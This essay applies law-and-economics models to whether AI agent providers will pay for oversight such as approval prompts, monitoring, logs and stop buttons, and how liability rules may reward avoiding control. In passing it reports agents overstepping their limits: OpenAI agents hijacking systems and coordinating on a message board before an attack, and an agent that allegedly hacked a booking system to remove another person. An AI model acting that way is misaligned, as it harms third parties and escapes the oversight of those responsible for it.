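An approval screen, an automatic check on risky commands or a detailed log costs the agent provider money, while much of the harm it prevents would fall on other people. The survey *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) sets out economists' standard model of when someone in that position will pay for a precaution. A simple version needs only five quantities.

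### The arithmetic of one safeguard

Suppose a provider's agent has a 2% chance each year (p0) of breaking into someone's computers and causing $1,000,000 of harm (H). The provider can spend $8,000 a year (c) on a check that stops the agent before it runs code against an unfamiliar system. The check lowers the yearly chance to 0.5% (p1).

Expected harm is the chance of the harm multiplied by its size, so it is $20,000 a year without the check and $5,000 with it. The check reduces expected harm by $15,000 and costs $8,000, so society gains $7,000 from it. In general, oversight is worth buying if (p0 − p1)H > c, where p0 and p1 are the chances of harm without and with oversight, H is the size of the harm, and c is the cost of oversight.

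If the provider would pay for just a share s of the harm, it buys the check only if s(p0 − p1)H > c.

| Provider's share of the harm | Expected saving to the provider | Buys the $8,000 check? |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $15,000 | Yes |
| 60% | $9,000 | Yes |
| 50% | $7,500 | No |
| 0% | $0 | No |

The threshold is $8,000 divided by $15,000, or about 53%. This assumes that adding the check does not change s, which is doubtful under some rules about control.

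Real providers also decide how much to spend on oversight, and each extra dollar usually prevents less harm than the one before. In Shavell's fuller version, a company that bears the whole loss keeps spending until another dollar would prevent less than a dollar of expected harm, and a company that bears a smaller share stops earlier. Oversight also costs more than engineers' wages, since a prompt that interrupts people may drive some of them to a competitor.

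### If the user is the actor

The provider's share is zero if a court treats the break-in as Ana's act alone, or if it finds nobody liable and the victim bears the loss. If a jury divides the blame, the provider's share could fall on either side of the threshold. Adding the check would have been cheaper for the provider at a 60% share but not at 50%.

If customers expect to pay for the harm themselves, the provider can regain its incentive to add the check by charging more for a safer agent. Suppose the provider has 1,000 customers, each equally likely to be the one whose agent breaks in. Each faces $20 a year in expected liability without the check and $5 with it. Ana should be willing to pay up to $15 more for the safer agent, and the check costs only $8 per customer, so the provider can sell it to her at a profit.

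That works only if Ana knows which agent is safer. If she knows only how risky agents are on average, no provider can charge more for being safer than average, so none will buy the check. A provider could offer to cover her losses, but customers who underestimate the risk won't pay extra for the promise. The consumer terms described earlier instead cap what the company owes and sometimes require the user to indemnify it.

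Businesses that build on another company's model can bargain better than Ana. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, analyzes a market in which one developer sells access to its model to several competing firms. Only the firms pay for accidents, but a safer model is worth more to them, so the developer recovers part of its safety spending through higher fees. It may still spend too little, because the firms keep some of the benefit. The analysis covers routine errors, not catastrophes, and depends on the firms having to pay for accidents.

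Reputation gives a company a reason to prevent harm only if customers hear about the harm and connect it with the company. Customers could not react to the hijackings by OpenAI's agents in May 2026, for example, until outside researchers discovered them.

*Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others* (Hay and Spier, 2005) shows that making only the user liable works well if she can pay for the harm and can see how safe the product is, because she then takes care and demands a safe product. Ana could not pay $1,000,000, so she would care too little about a check that mainly protects other people. For users like her, Hay and Spier would generally make the manufacturer pay whatever the user cannot.

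They also give an example in which this goes wrong. A product costs $10 to make. Of its buyers, 99% are harmless and value it at $12.99, while 1% value it at $310.01 and cause $300 of harm each. If the manufacturer has to cover the harm, it must charge everyone $13, and the harmless buyers leave. The price then rises to $310, which the harmful buyers still pay.

An agent provider could face this problem if a few customers run dangerous tasks and the rest run low-risk ones, such as buying a coffee machine. But Hay and Spier assume the manufacturer cannot tell its customers apart. A provider whose servers run every step can see what its agents are doing, and could charge more for risky uses or refuse them.

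### Negligence and strict liability as incentives

A strictly liable provider pays for every break-in, so it expects to pay $13,000 with the check ($8,000 for the check and $5,000 for the remaining harm) and $20,000 without it. Under negligence, a provider that takes the care a court requires owes nothing for the remaining harm, so it expects to pay $8,000 with the check and $20,000 without it. The provider buys the check under both rules because doing so costs less.

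A negligence rule can lead the provider to add the check even when its share of liability, s, is smaller. A provider that skips the check faces liability of s times $20,000, and one that adds it faces none, so the provider adds the check once s exceeds 40%. This holds only if a careless provider must also pay for break-ins the check would have missed. If courts can identify those break-ins and excuse the provider from paying for them, the threshold returns to 53%.

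The bigger difference is that under strict liability a court needs to know only that the agent caused the harm and how large the harm was. Under negligence it must also work out how much care was worth taking and how much the provider took. Courts cannot see some kinds of care. Shavell's example is how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror. For an AI developer, it might be how hard engineers looked for the cause of a strange test result. A company has little reason to spend on such care under negligence, but strict liability gives it a reason, because the care reduces what it expects to pay.

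Mukherjee and Chang are more hopeful about what courts can see. They would treat weak safeguards, missing human oversight and training choices as evidence of carelessness. They argue that a developer that ignores warnings it already has is in a worse position than a tugboat operator who failed to get the means of learning about a danger.

Visible oversight is not always effective. A permission prompt is easy to show to a jury, but most testers in Anthropic's study approved the dangerous command despite the prompt. A provider that worries about negligence claims may add more prompts, whereas a strictly liable provider has a reason to check whether users read them.

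The choice between the two rules also affects how widely companies release agents. Suppose an agent earns its provider $11,000 a year before the check and any damages. Under negligence, the provider pays $8,000 for the check, keeps $3,000 and releases the product. Under strict liability, it would also pay $5,000 for the remaining harm and lose $2,000, so it withholds the product. If $11,000 is the agent's whole value, withholding it is right. But if users get much more out of the agent than they pay for it, strict liability may keep a worthwhile product off the market.

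American courts generally reserve strict liability for activities that are both dangerous and uncommon. In *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, Shavell (2018) argues against requiring that the activity be uncommon. The requirement would suit AI agents badly, because strict liability would stop applying to them as they became common, just as the harm that occurs despite providers' care was growing.

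Courts will probably keep applying negligence for now. Ryan Calo, a law professor quoted in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, thinks courts are unlikely to hold AI makers strictly liable if they consider AI socially useful. He expects negligence liability to improve testing and controls anyway, as it has in computer security. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) also leans towards negligence, arguing that agents resemble services more than products as they become more autonomous.

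A negligence standard can also discourage companies that might build safer agents. Kolt considers a rule that would hold agents built for a specialised field to a higher standard of care than general ones. Large developers might then avoid specialised agents and leave them to companies with less money, whose products could be less safe.

### If both the user and the developer can take care

Early writers on accident law, such as Calabresi, looked for the person who could avoid an accident most cheaply. For the $900 coffee machine, that may well be Ana, who knew her budget and could have given the agent a payment card with a $200 limit.

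The developer is the better candidate to bear liability for the break-in. To prevent it, Ana would have had to stay up all night and judge code she cannot read, while the developer can write one safety check and use it for every customer. The developer also sees failures across all its customers and may be able to change the model. Legal scholar Anat Lior told Axios that the leading AI companies are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, though companies that host or deploy a model may deserve a share when their choices contribute to the harm.

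As Shavell points out, looking for the cheapest avoider makes sense only if either party could prevent the accident alone. Often both have to take precautions. For example, the provider's check may work only if Ana doesn't give the agent an administrator's password.

Splitting the loss between Ana and the provider in fixed shares can leave both careless. If each bears half, the provider skips the check because its share is below 53%. A negligence rule avoids this problem in principle. If only one of them takes proper care, the other owes the full $1,000,000, so each has a reason to be careful as long as the other is.

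In practice, whoever acted last may be blamed. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), current rules expose the person who approves the final step to liability, but not the designer of the memory system that caused the error. Any party that could reduce the risk but faces no liability will tend to do too little to reduce it.

### Harms larger than a company's assets

A company cannot pay more than it has. If the provider's assets are $400,000, a $1,000,000 judgment costs it only $400,000, so it bears 40% of the loss even if the court holds it fully liable. The check then saves the provider $6,000 but costs $8,000. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, after *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986). It weakens incentives most for small providers, but the damages from a large enough catastrophe would exceed any developer's assets.

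Legislators could require providers to carry insurance. If an insurer charges $20,000 a year without the check and $5,000 with it, the provider saves the full $15,000 in premiums by buying the check. An insurer that cannot tell whether a provider uses the check has to charge the same premium either way, so a fully insured provider gains nothing from it. For this reason, *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2005) concludes that compulsory insurance tends to improve care when insurers can observe it and weaken care when they cannot. Requiring a minimum level of assets instead can exclude small companies whose products do more good than harm.

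In 2001, Texas began requiring oil and gas drillers to insure against damage beyond their own assets. Insurers set premiums partly by each driller's safety record, and the drillers with the worst records left the market. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) found that small firms' environmental records improved substantially and their production fell. *Risky business* (American Economic Association, 2019) shows that violations of water-protection rules fell among small drillers in the two years after the change but did not change meaningfully among large ones.

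This is good evidence that companies take more risk when they cannot pay for the damage. The result may be harder to repeat with AI agents, because an insurer can count a driller's past violations, but a new model has little history. Companies can also move the risk elsewhere. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, 2026) found that low-revenue wells were especially likely to be transferred to lower-revenue firms, and that transferred wells were less likely to be plugged. An AI company could similarly put its riskiest agents in a subsidiary with little money.

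### Harms nobody traces or sues over

If victims can trace only one break-in in four, a fully liable provider expects to pay for a quarter of the harm and won't pay for the check. Shavell's remedy is to multiply damages by four in the cases that reach court. A judge would need a reasonable estimate of how many cases never reach court.

Sometimes the victim can narrow the source of the harm to a few suspects. If three companies' agents visited a database and each is equally likely to have leaked it, none is more than 50% likely to be responsible, so under the usual rule none pays. Courts have sometimes made each company pay in proportion to the probability that it caused the harm, which can preserve the incentive to spend on oversight if the courts estimate the probabilities correctly.

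Liability also does little to encourage precautions when a loss is too small to sue over. Axios describes an Australian who asked an agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else. Few people would pay a lawyer over a missed class. Shavell imagines a $100 loss that is certain to happen unless the injurer spends $1 on a precaution, which lowers the chance to 1%. If suing costs $200, the victim won't sue, so the injurer won't spend the $1.

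### Evidence from other industries

No study has measured how liability changes spending on AI oversight. The closest large body of evidence concerns medical devices. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) followed 45 leading device makers from 1995 to 2020. When a company faced a major group of lawsuits over a type of device, it became about 40% less likely to seek approval for new products of that type. The lawsuits lasted about seven years on average, and applications recovered within roughly two years after they ended. The slowdown did not spread to other types of device or to patenting.

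Devices introduced during and after the lawsuits also appeared safer, since deaths and injuries made up a smaller share of their reported problems. The paper had no data on how often doctors used each device, so it could not calculate the risk per patient.

The slowdown occurred partly because device makers feared that plaintiffs' lawyers would use a redesign as evidence that the old product was defective. This should concern AI companies because an agent provider's own lawyers might advise against adding an obvious safeguard during a lawsuit, even though the provider can change its software in days.

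Liability did much more damage to medical implants. After an implant maker went bankrupt in 1990, patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a material for its jaw implants. Large suppliers then stopped selling to implant makers. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, compared patents for implants with patents for other devices, leaving out the two types of implant at the centre of the lawsuits. Implant patents fell by 36% relative to the rest. In 1998 Congress protected suppliers that had no part in designing or making the implants, and patenting recovered four to five years later.

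Galasso and Luo name AI as a field where this could happen again. A model developer resembles DuPont in selling one input to many industries, but two differences weaken the comparison. Implants were a small part of the suppliers' business, so they lost little by leaving, whereas agents are a major product for AI companies. DuPont also had no control over how an implant worked, while the model largely determines what an agent does. A developer might still refuse to serve a few risky fields, such as medicine.

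Other research contradicts the idea that liability usually suppresses innovation. Galasso and Luo cite a study of large American companies in the 1980s, which found that those with higher liability insurance costs also spent more on research. Their own earlier work found fewer medical-device patents in states that reduced doctors' exposure to malpractice claims. Companies may invent more when there is demand for safer products. But patents and research budgets are only rough measures of whether a company pays for a check that works.

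### Lawsuits or rules

A sound economic argument supports the Trump administration's preference for lawsuits over new rules. Companies usually know more than regulators about which safeguards are feasible, and liability lets them choose. Ryan Clarkson told Axios that with Washington deadlocked, law firms like his can act almost as "private attorneys general", though he has an obvious interest in that view because his firm has sued several AI companies.

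The expectation of a lawsuit makes a company buy the check beforehand, so critics' objection that lawsuits come too late is weaker than it sounds for ordinary harms. The objection is strong when the harm is irreversible or larger than the company could pay for. Lawsuits are also expensive. Polinsky and Shavell (2010) report that moving a dollar to the victim of a product accident costs more than a dollar in legal expenses on average. They think product liability is often unwarranted where market forces and regulation already keep products safe. That conclusion doesn't fit the hacked shop, which was never the provider's customer and has little regulation to rely on.

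Rules can address some of these gaps, but they have drawbacks. In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety standard raises investment, but a strict one can slow adoption or drive the model developer out of the market. Disclosure rules would make lawsuits more effective. For twenty years, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) kept some reports of device problems out of its public database. Galasso and Luo found that public reports made lawsuits more likely, while hidden ones did not. An agent provider may likewise face little liability for incidents it has no duty to report.

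Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, considers two alternatives to ordinary lawsuits. One gives companies immunity if they accept measures such as outside audits. Similarly, under American law, patients generally cannot sue over the design of a medical device that has passed the FDA's strictest review. Immunity would reduce the provider's share of liability to zero, so whether it added the $8,000 check would depend on whether the auditors required it. The other is a fund that compensates victims regardless of who was at fault. It would pay the hacked shop faster than a lawsuit could, but if every provider paid the same fee, none would save money by adding the check.

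## When control over the agent creates liability

The calculation with the $8,000 check assumed that the provider's share of the harm stays the same whether or not it adds the check. That assumption is doubtful under several rules. A court may hold a company responsible because it could control what happened, so adding oversight may increase the company's liability.

### The forum that moderated

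Courts faced this problem early in the history of online services. The online service Prodigy ran a message board about investing called Money Talk. In October 1994, an anonymous user posted that the brokerage firm Stratton Oakmont and its president had committed fraud and other crimes. The firm sued Prodigy for $200 million.

In defamation law, a publisher such as a newspaper is liable for what it prints, but a distributor such as a bookshop is liable only if it knew or had reason to know of the libel. In 1991 a federal judge had classed another service, CompuServe, as a distributor. Prodigy did more than CompuServe to moderate its boards, with content guidelines, software that screened posts for offensive language, and "Board Leaders" who enforced the guidelines. Internet Library, a site that summarises court decisions, notes that these efforts fell far short of covering every message.

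In May 1995 Stuart Ain, a New York trial judge, held that Prodigy was a publisher because it exercised editorial control over its message boards. Issues in Internet Law reproduces the passage in which he wrote that Prodigy's "conscious choice, to gain the benefits of editorial control" had exposed it to more liability than CompuServe, which meant Prodigy would have been safer if it had not controlled the boards.

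Prodigy moderated partly to attract customers who wanted a family-oriented service, and Ain expected such customers to make the extra risk of liability worthwhile. He thought people who feared that other services would now stop moderating wrongly assumed that the market would not pay for control.

The two sides settled, so no appeals court reviewed that answer. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Broker drops suit against Prodigy over anonymous statements*, Prodigy said it was sorry if the posts had injured anyone's reputation, but its lawyers said this was not an apology. In 1999, in another libel case against Prodigy, New York's highest court held that the company was not the publisher of an impostor's messages because its role had been passive.

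By then Congress had passed Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. One of its stated aims is to "remove disincentives" for blocking and filtering technology, and the committee report on the final bill named *Stratton Oakmont* as a decision it was meant to overrule. The law does this mainly through subsection (c)(1), which stops courts from treating a service as the publisher of other people's words. Subsection (c)(2) covers complaints about blocking or removal. It protects a service that in good faith removes material it considers objectionable, and one that gives other people the tools to block such material.

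Congress did not require moderation in return. A service that removes nothing gets the same protection under (c)(1) as one that employs thousands of moderators.

Neither subsection gives much protection to a provider that oversees its agent's actions. If the provider's software blocks an abusive email from Ana's agent, (c)(2) may defeat a complaint from Ana. But (c)(2) covers access to "material", so it offers little protection to a provider that stops a payment or a command. It also does not prevent a court from citing the provider's power to stop the agent as proof of control in a hacking or copyright case.

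### When a provider refuses free oversight

Suppose the provider bears a share s0 of the harm without oversight and a share s1 with it. As before, p0 and p1 are the yearly chances of harm without and with oversight, and H is the size of the harm. The provider expects to pay s0·p0·H a year without oversight and s1·p1·H with it. Since H is the same in both cases, the provider loses money by adding oversight whenever s1·p1 > s0·p0, even if the oversight itself is free.

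Suppose the check from the earlier example still lowers the chance of a $1,000,000 break-in from 2% to 0.5%, but costs nothing. If the provider is liable for 10% of the loss without the check and 60% with it, adding the check raises its expected liability from $2,000 a year to $3,000. The provider saves $1,000 a year by refusing to add the check, but everyone else faces $16,000 more in expected harm.

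This check cuts the risk to a quarter, so the provider would refuse it only if it raised the provider's share of liability more than fourfold, for example from 10% to above 40%. A provider that already bears 25% or more would never refuse the free check, because its share cannot exceed 100%. The danger of refusal is therefore greatest under rules that leave the provider with almost no liability as long as it exercises little control over the agent. It is also greater for modest safeguards, since one that only halves the risk becomes unattractive if the share more than doubles.

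Increasing the provider's share of liability when it adds a safeguard also discourages safeguards that cost money. If its share stays constant, the provider buys the $8,000 check whenever that share is above about 53%. If the check would raise its share to 100%, the provider buys it only if it already bears more than 65%.

Judge Ain's reply fits into the model too. If the provider has 1,000 customers, it would recover the $1,000 if each paid $1 a year more for a safer agent. But Prodigy's customers wanted clean message boards for themselves, while the check on Ana's agent mostly protects a shop's database. Ana might pay the extra dollar if she thought the shop could sue her.

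### Four kinds of oversight under six rules

The table applies this to four measures and shows how each affects the provider's share of liability if harm still occurs. It does not account for the possibility that a measure also makes harm rarer. "Settled" means that a statute or a line of decisions supports the result, "likely" means that the result follows from existing rules that courts have not yet applied to such a case, and "open" means that a judge could reasonably decide either way.

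| Rule | Monitoring on the provider's servers | Approval prompts | Spending and permission limits | Power to stop a running agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Unchanged (likely) | Mixed (open) | Raises slightly (open) | Unchanged (likely) |
| Access | Unchanged if only the user's device contacts the site (likely) | Lowers (likely) | Mixed (open) | Raises (open) |
| Section 230 | Unchanged (settled) | Unchanged (likely) | Unchanged (settled) | Unchanged (likely) |
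| Copyright | Raises (likely) | Lowers (likely) | Raises (open) | Raises (open) |
| Negligence | Lowers, unless the provider ignores what it sees (likely) | Lowers (open) | Lowers (likely) | Lowers, unless the provider fails to use it (likely) |
| Product liability | Unchanged (open) | Lowers (open) | Lowers (likely) | Lowers (open) |

Under agency law, the relevant control is Ana's, because a principal controls her legal agent. The prompts and limits she sets give her more control over the company's service, which makes it slightly easier to call the company her legal agent and hold it to a duty of loyalty. But when she approves a purchase, she also authorises it. The provider's own powers matter little now, but they would matter much more if courts reworked agency law to cover what Lee calls the developer's "persistent, extensive, obscured, though incomplete influence" over the agent.

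Section 230 does the most to protect providers that screen messages, which is what Congress wrote it to do. If Ana or a stranger wrote the message, the provider can screen it without becoming its publisher. If the agent invented the message, the provider is probably exposed to liability whether or not it screens. Screening can itself create liability when a safety filter rewrites a message it could have blocked, because a provider whose filter turns a rude but true complaint into a polite but false one has become an author.

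Copyright law gives providers the clearest reason to limit their control over an agent. A host that learns of an infringing file has to remove it or lose the safe harbour, and a host that monitors will learn of more such files. The ability to supervise is also half of the test for vicarious liability, and the safe harbour has a similar condition on profit and control, though a publisher would still have to prove the financial half. Approval prompts help the provider, because if Ana approves the download of a particular manual, she is the one who pressed the button. Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's post, expects a provider to become the copier, or the visitor to a website, once its help crosses an "invisible line". Because the position of that line is unclear, a cautious company will limit its help more than the law may require.

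Negligence law mostly gives the opposite incentive, because a spending limit is evidence that the provider took care, and not having one is evidence against it. Monitoring is riskier, because a provider that saw an alarm and did nothing is worse off than one that had no alarm. OpenAI's staff noticed its agents' message board weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and a plaintiff would certainly use this. American courts can also impose a duty on a company that volunteers to protect other people and does it carelessly, if someone relied on the protection or the company made the danger worse. The hacked shop had never heard of the provider's safety check, so it could hardly claim to have relied on it.

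In product liability, a hard spending limit makes an agent's design safer. Europe's rule on defects that appear after a sale applies while the manufacturer can still update the product. Practically every agent provider can do that, so leaving out a stop button would not exempt a provider from the rule.

Similarly, under American agency law, a right of control counts even if nobody uses it. Such a rule does not discourage a company from using power it already has. Problems arise when a rule makes a company better off if it gives up that power or avoids knowledge.

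Across all the table's columns, approval prompts look like the best option for the provider. Yet most testers in Anthropic's study approved an obviously dangerous command. Together, the rules favour oversight that moves the decision to Ana, whether or not she makes it well.

### What counts as control over the agent?

The access row is uncertain because the Ninth Circuit declined to decide whether Perplexity's "control over" its assistant could, on different evidence, mean that Perplexity itself enters Amazon's computers.

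Lawyers have had to guess how much control is too much. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) predicts that courts will look at how far the developer controls the agent's "specific interactions" with the website. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) warns that a company could be liable if it exercises greater control over its agent, and also if the agent has greater autonomy. Cooley's two warnings are consistent if the issue is how much the user decides, even though tighter company control leaves the agent less autonomy. In that case, a provider worried about liability will show Ana more prompts so that she makes more of the decisions.

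Amazon could cite a stop button as evidence that Perplexity controls its shopping assistant. Amazon's lawyer argued that Perplexity must be accessing the store because the shopping stops if someone cuts the connection to Perplexity's servers, and a stop button would have the same effect. A safety rule for a particular site would give Amazon an even stronger argument. If Perplexity made its assistant ask the user before every Amazon checkout, it would be controlling a specific interaction with Amazon's website.

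The better reading is that control means directing the agent into the site, not merely being able to stop it. Ana could have phoned Ben in the shop and told him to come home, but that would not mean she had walked into the shop. A judge could accept this and still find that Perplexity directs the entry, because its servers determine the agent's clicks. That would decide the case, whether or not Perplexity could also stop the agent.

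Wu would avoid the question by asking whose task the agent is carrying out. Wu would treat the provider as acting for itself once it uses the session for anything that the user's "immediate command" does not require. Ana's immediate command is to buy a coffee machine, which doesn't require software that watches for break-ins. A provider that keeps her screenshots to improve its detection for other customers goes even further beyond what she asked for. Wu is concerned with providers' commercial projects, such as copying a shop's catalogue, and would probably not want to penalise security work. A court that adopts the test should make a small change to it and expressly exempt security work.

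### Keeping the servers away from the shop

After the ruling, the law firm Wilson Sonsini advised agent providers to "avoid direct connections" between their own systems and the websites their agents visit, and to ask who ultimately controls what the tool does. Ropes & Gray likewise considers a design less risky if the user's device remains the point of contact. Miller (2026) writes in *Amazon loss in US Perplexity AI case could rewrite rules* that the ruling could be a "powerful incentive" for developers to run agents through users' browsers and devices.

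Moving parts of an agent from the company's servers to the user's computer may weaken oversight, depending on which parts move. Comet's browser runs on the user's computer, but its model runs on Perplexity's servers, so the company can inspect a screenshot before it sends the next instruction, refuse a suspicious step, or stop the agent by sending no further instructions. Perplexity can therefore do most of the monitoring it could do if the whole browser ran on its own machines.

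Some safeguards are harder to apply when the agent runs on Ana's laptop. A screenshot shows what is on the screen but not everything the browser sent, so the company may have to trust a report from software on a laptop it doesn't control. It also can't block the agent's requests at the edge of its own network, as it could if all the agent's traffic passed through there. An agent that goes wrong on her laptop may be able to reach her files, whereas one on a disposable virtual computer can damage little of hers.

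The local design also has a security advantage. Digital Commerce 360 (2025) quotes Perplexity's statement that Comet keeps users' login details only on their devices and "never on Perplexity's servers". With this design, a thief who broke into those servers could not steal users' Amazon passwords from them.

The advice about control could weaken monitoring, whereas the advice about connections mainly changes where monitoring happens. To show that it had no control, a company would put the model on the laptop too, collect no screenshots and keep no way to interrupt a task. It would then learn of a break-in only if somebody complained. Small models can already do simple tasks this way, and as they improve, a broad reading of "control" would make the unsupervised version legally safer to sell.

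Providers may also be tempted to keep fewer records of what their agents do, because a provider that never recorded a step has no record of it to hand over. But a judge may draw conclusions from missing records if the provider destroyed them after it expected a lawsuit. Constantin reports that Amazon accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, and that accusation may depend on what Perplexity's servers recorded. ComplexDiscovery's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Amazon Injunction* presents agent logs as an emerging issue in discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over evidence.

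### Have companies avoided oversight?

So far, the argument that AI companies avoid oversight to escape liability rests on predictions. Miller describes an incentive, and the four law firms' notes on the ruling contain no example of a provider that redesigned its agent or dropped a safeguard in response. Comet is not an example, because Perplexity built it before the ruling.

The evidence from companies' public actions is mixed. Perplexity announced permission prompts in the month that Amazon sued it, which fits the theory that prompts are legally attractive, but also the simpler explanation that Perplexity wanted to reassure customers. Wu sees agents moving onto providers' servers, the opposite of what the ruling would encourage. In the months after the ruling, Anthropic replaced many of its prompts with an automatic check, taking over decisions from users, although a shop is less likely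 to sue over its coding agent.

Older evidence from other industries is only suggestive. Prodigy told the court that it had changed the way it ran its boards after 1993, but the change came before Ain's decision, so it can't have been a response to it. The closest parallel is in Galasso and Luo's study, where medical-device makers held back redesigns partly because they feared how plaintiffs would use them. AI companies' lawyers may well advise the same caution, but such advice is usually confidential.

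### Three ways to remove the penalty

Legislators or courts could change the provider's share when it has no check, its share when it has one, or both. For each remedy, the table shows the most the provider would pay for the free check described earlier.

| Rule | Share without and with the check | Expected liability without and with it | Most the provider would pay for the check |
|---|---|---|---|
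| Control creates liability | 10% and 60% | $2,000 and $3,000 | Nothing |
| Immunity for providers that use the check | 10% and 0% | $2,000 and $0 | $2,000 |
| The check cannot prove control | 10% and 10% | $2,000 and $500 | $1,500 |
| A duty that applies whoever the actor is | 60% and 60% | $12,000 and $3,000 | $9,000 |

All three remedies would get a free check adopted, but only the duty would get the $8,000 check adopted.

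Conditional protection appeals to companies because they know what they must do to qualify. A statute could list measures, such as a tamper-evident log and a block on running code against unfamiliar systems, and protect any provider that uses them. Copyright's safe harbour already works partly like this, since it requires a policy for closing repeat infringers' accounts. The objection is that companies will do only what is on the list. If legislators had written the list in 2024, it would probably have included approval prompts, and providers would now be protected for using a safeguard that most of Anthropic's testers clicked through. Full immunity would also leave victims of the remaining break-ins with no compensation. Reducing liability only partly would be fairer to them and give providers some reason to improve on the list.

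The narrower remedy is to forbid anyone to use a safety measure as proof of control. Federal Rule of Evidence 407 partly does this in American law, since it bars a plaintiff from proving negligence or a defect by showing that the defendant took a precaution after the accident. But the rule does not cover precautions that were already in place, and it allows later ones as evidence of control if the defendant disputes having it. That exception makes sense when two companies each deny owning a broken staircase. With AI agents, however, it discourages oversight, because a plaintiff can use safeguards a company added after an accident to argue that the company controlled the agent.

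Safety measures are hard to define. The server that looks for break-ins may also steer Ana to a seller that pays the provider a commission, and a company could label the whole system "safety" to keep it from the jury. The shop may also have a fair reason to use the evidence, since to prove that the provider carelessly failed to stop the agent, it must show that the provider could have stopped it. A sensible rule would exclude the evidence only on the question of who acted and allow it on whether the provider took care. Judges could achieve most of this without Congress by reading "control" in access cases to mean directing the entry.

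The third remedy gives the provider duties that don't depend on who the actor is. Negligence law already does this to some extent, but the shop's claim may fail because its loss is purely financial. A statute could go further and require anyone who supplies an agent that can run code or spend money to keep logs and be able to stop the agent. A provider that didn't comply would be liable to the victim. The EU's AI Act already requires that people be able to interrupt high-risk systems with a stop button or something similar, but a shopping agent would not normally be classed as high-risk.

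Such a duty is the best of the three options because a provider gains nothing by avoiding control over the agent. But it has drawbacks that the arithmetic leaves out. A regulator or court has to decide how much oversight is enough, and small companies may find it expensive. A provider that must be able to watch and stop every agent also has power over what its customers do, and governments will ask to use that power. Finally, the duty requires someone who can perform it. If Ana downloads an open-weight model and runs it on her own laptop with free software, no company is in a position to stop it, and neither is Ana while she is asleep.
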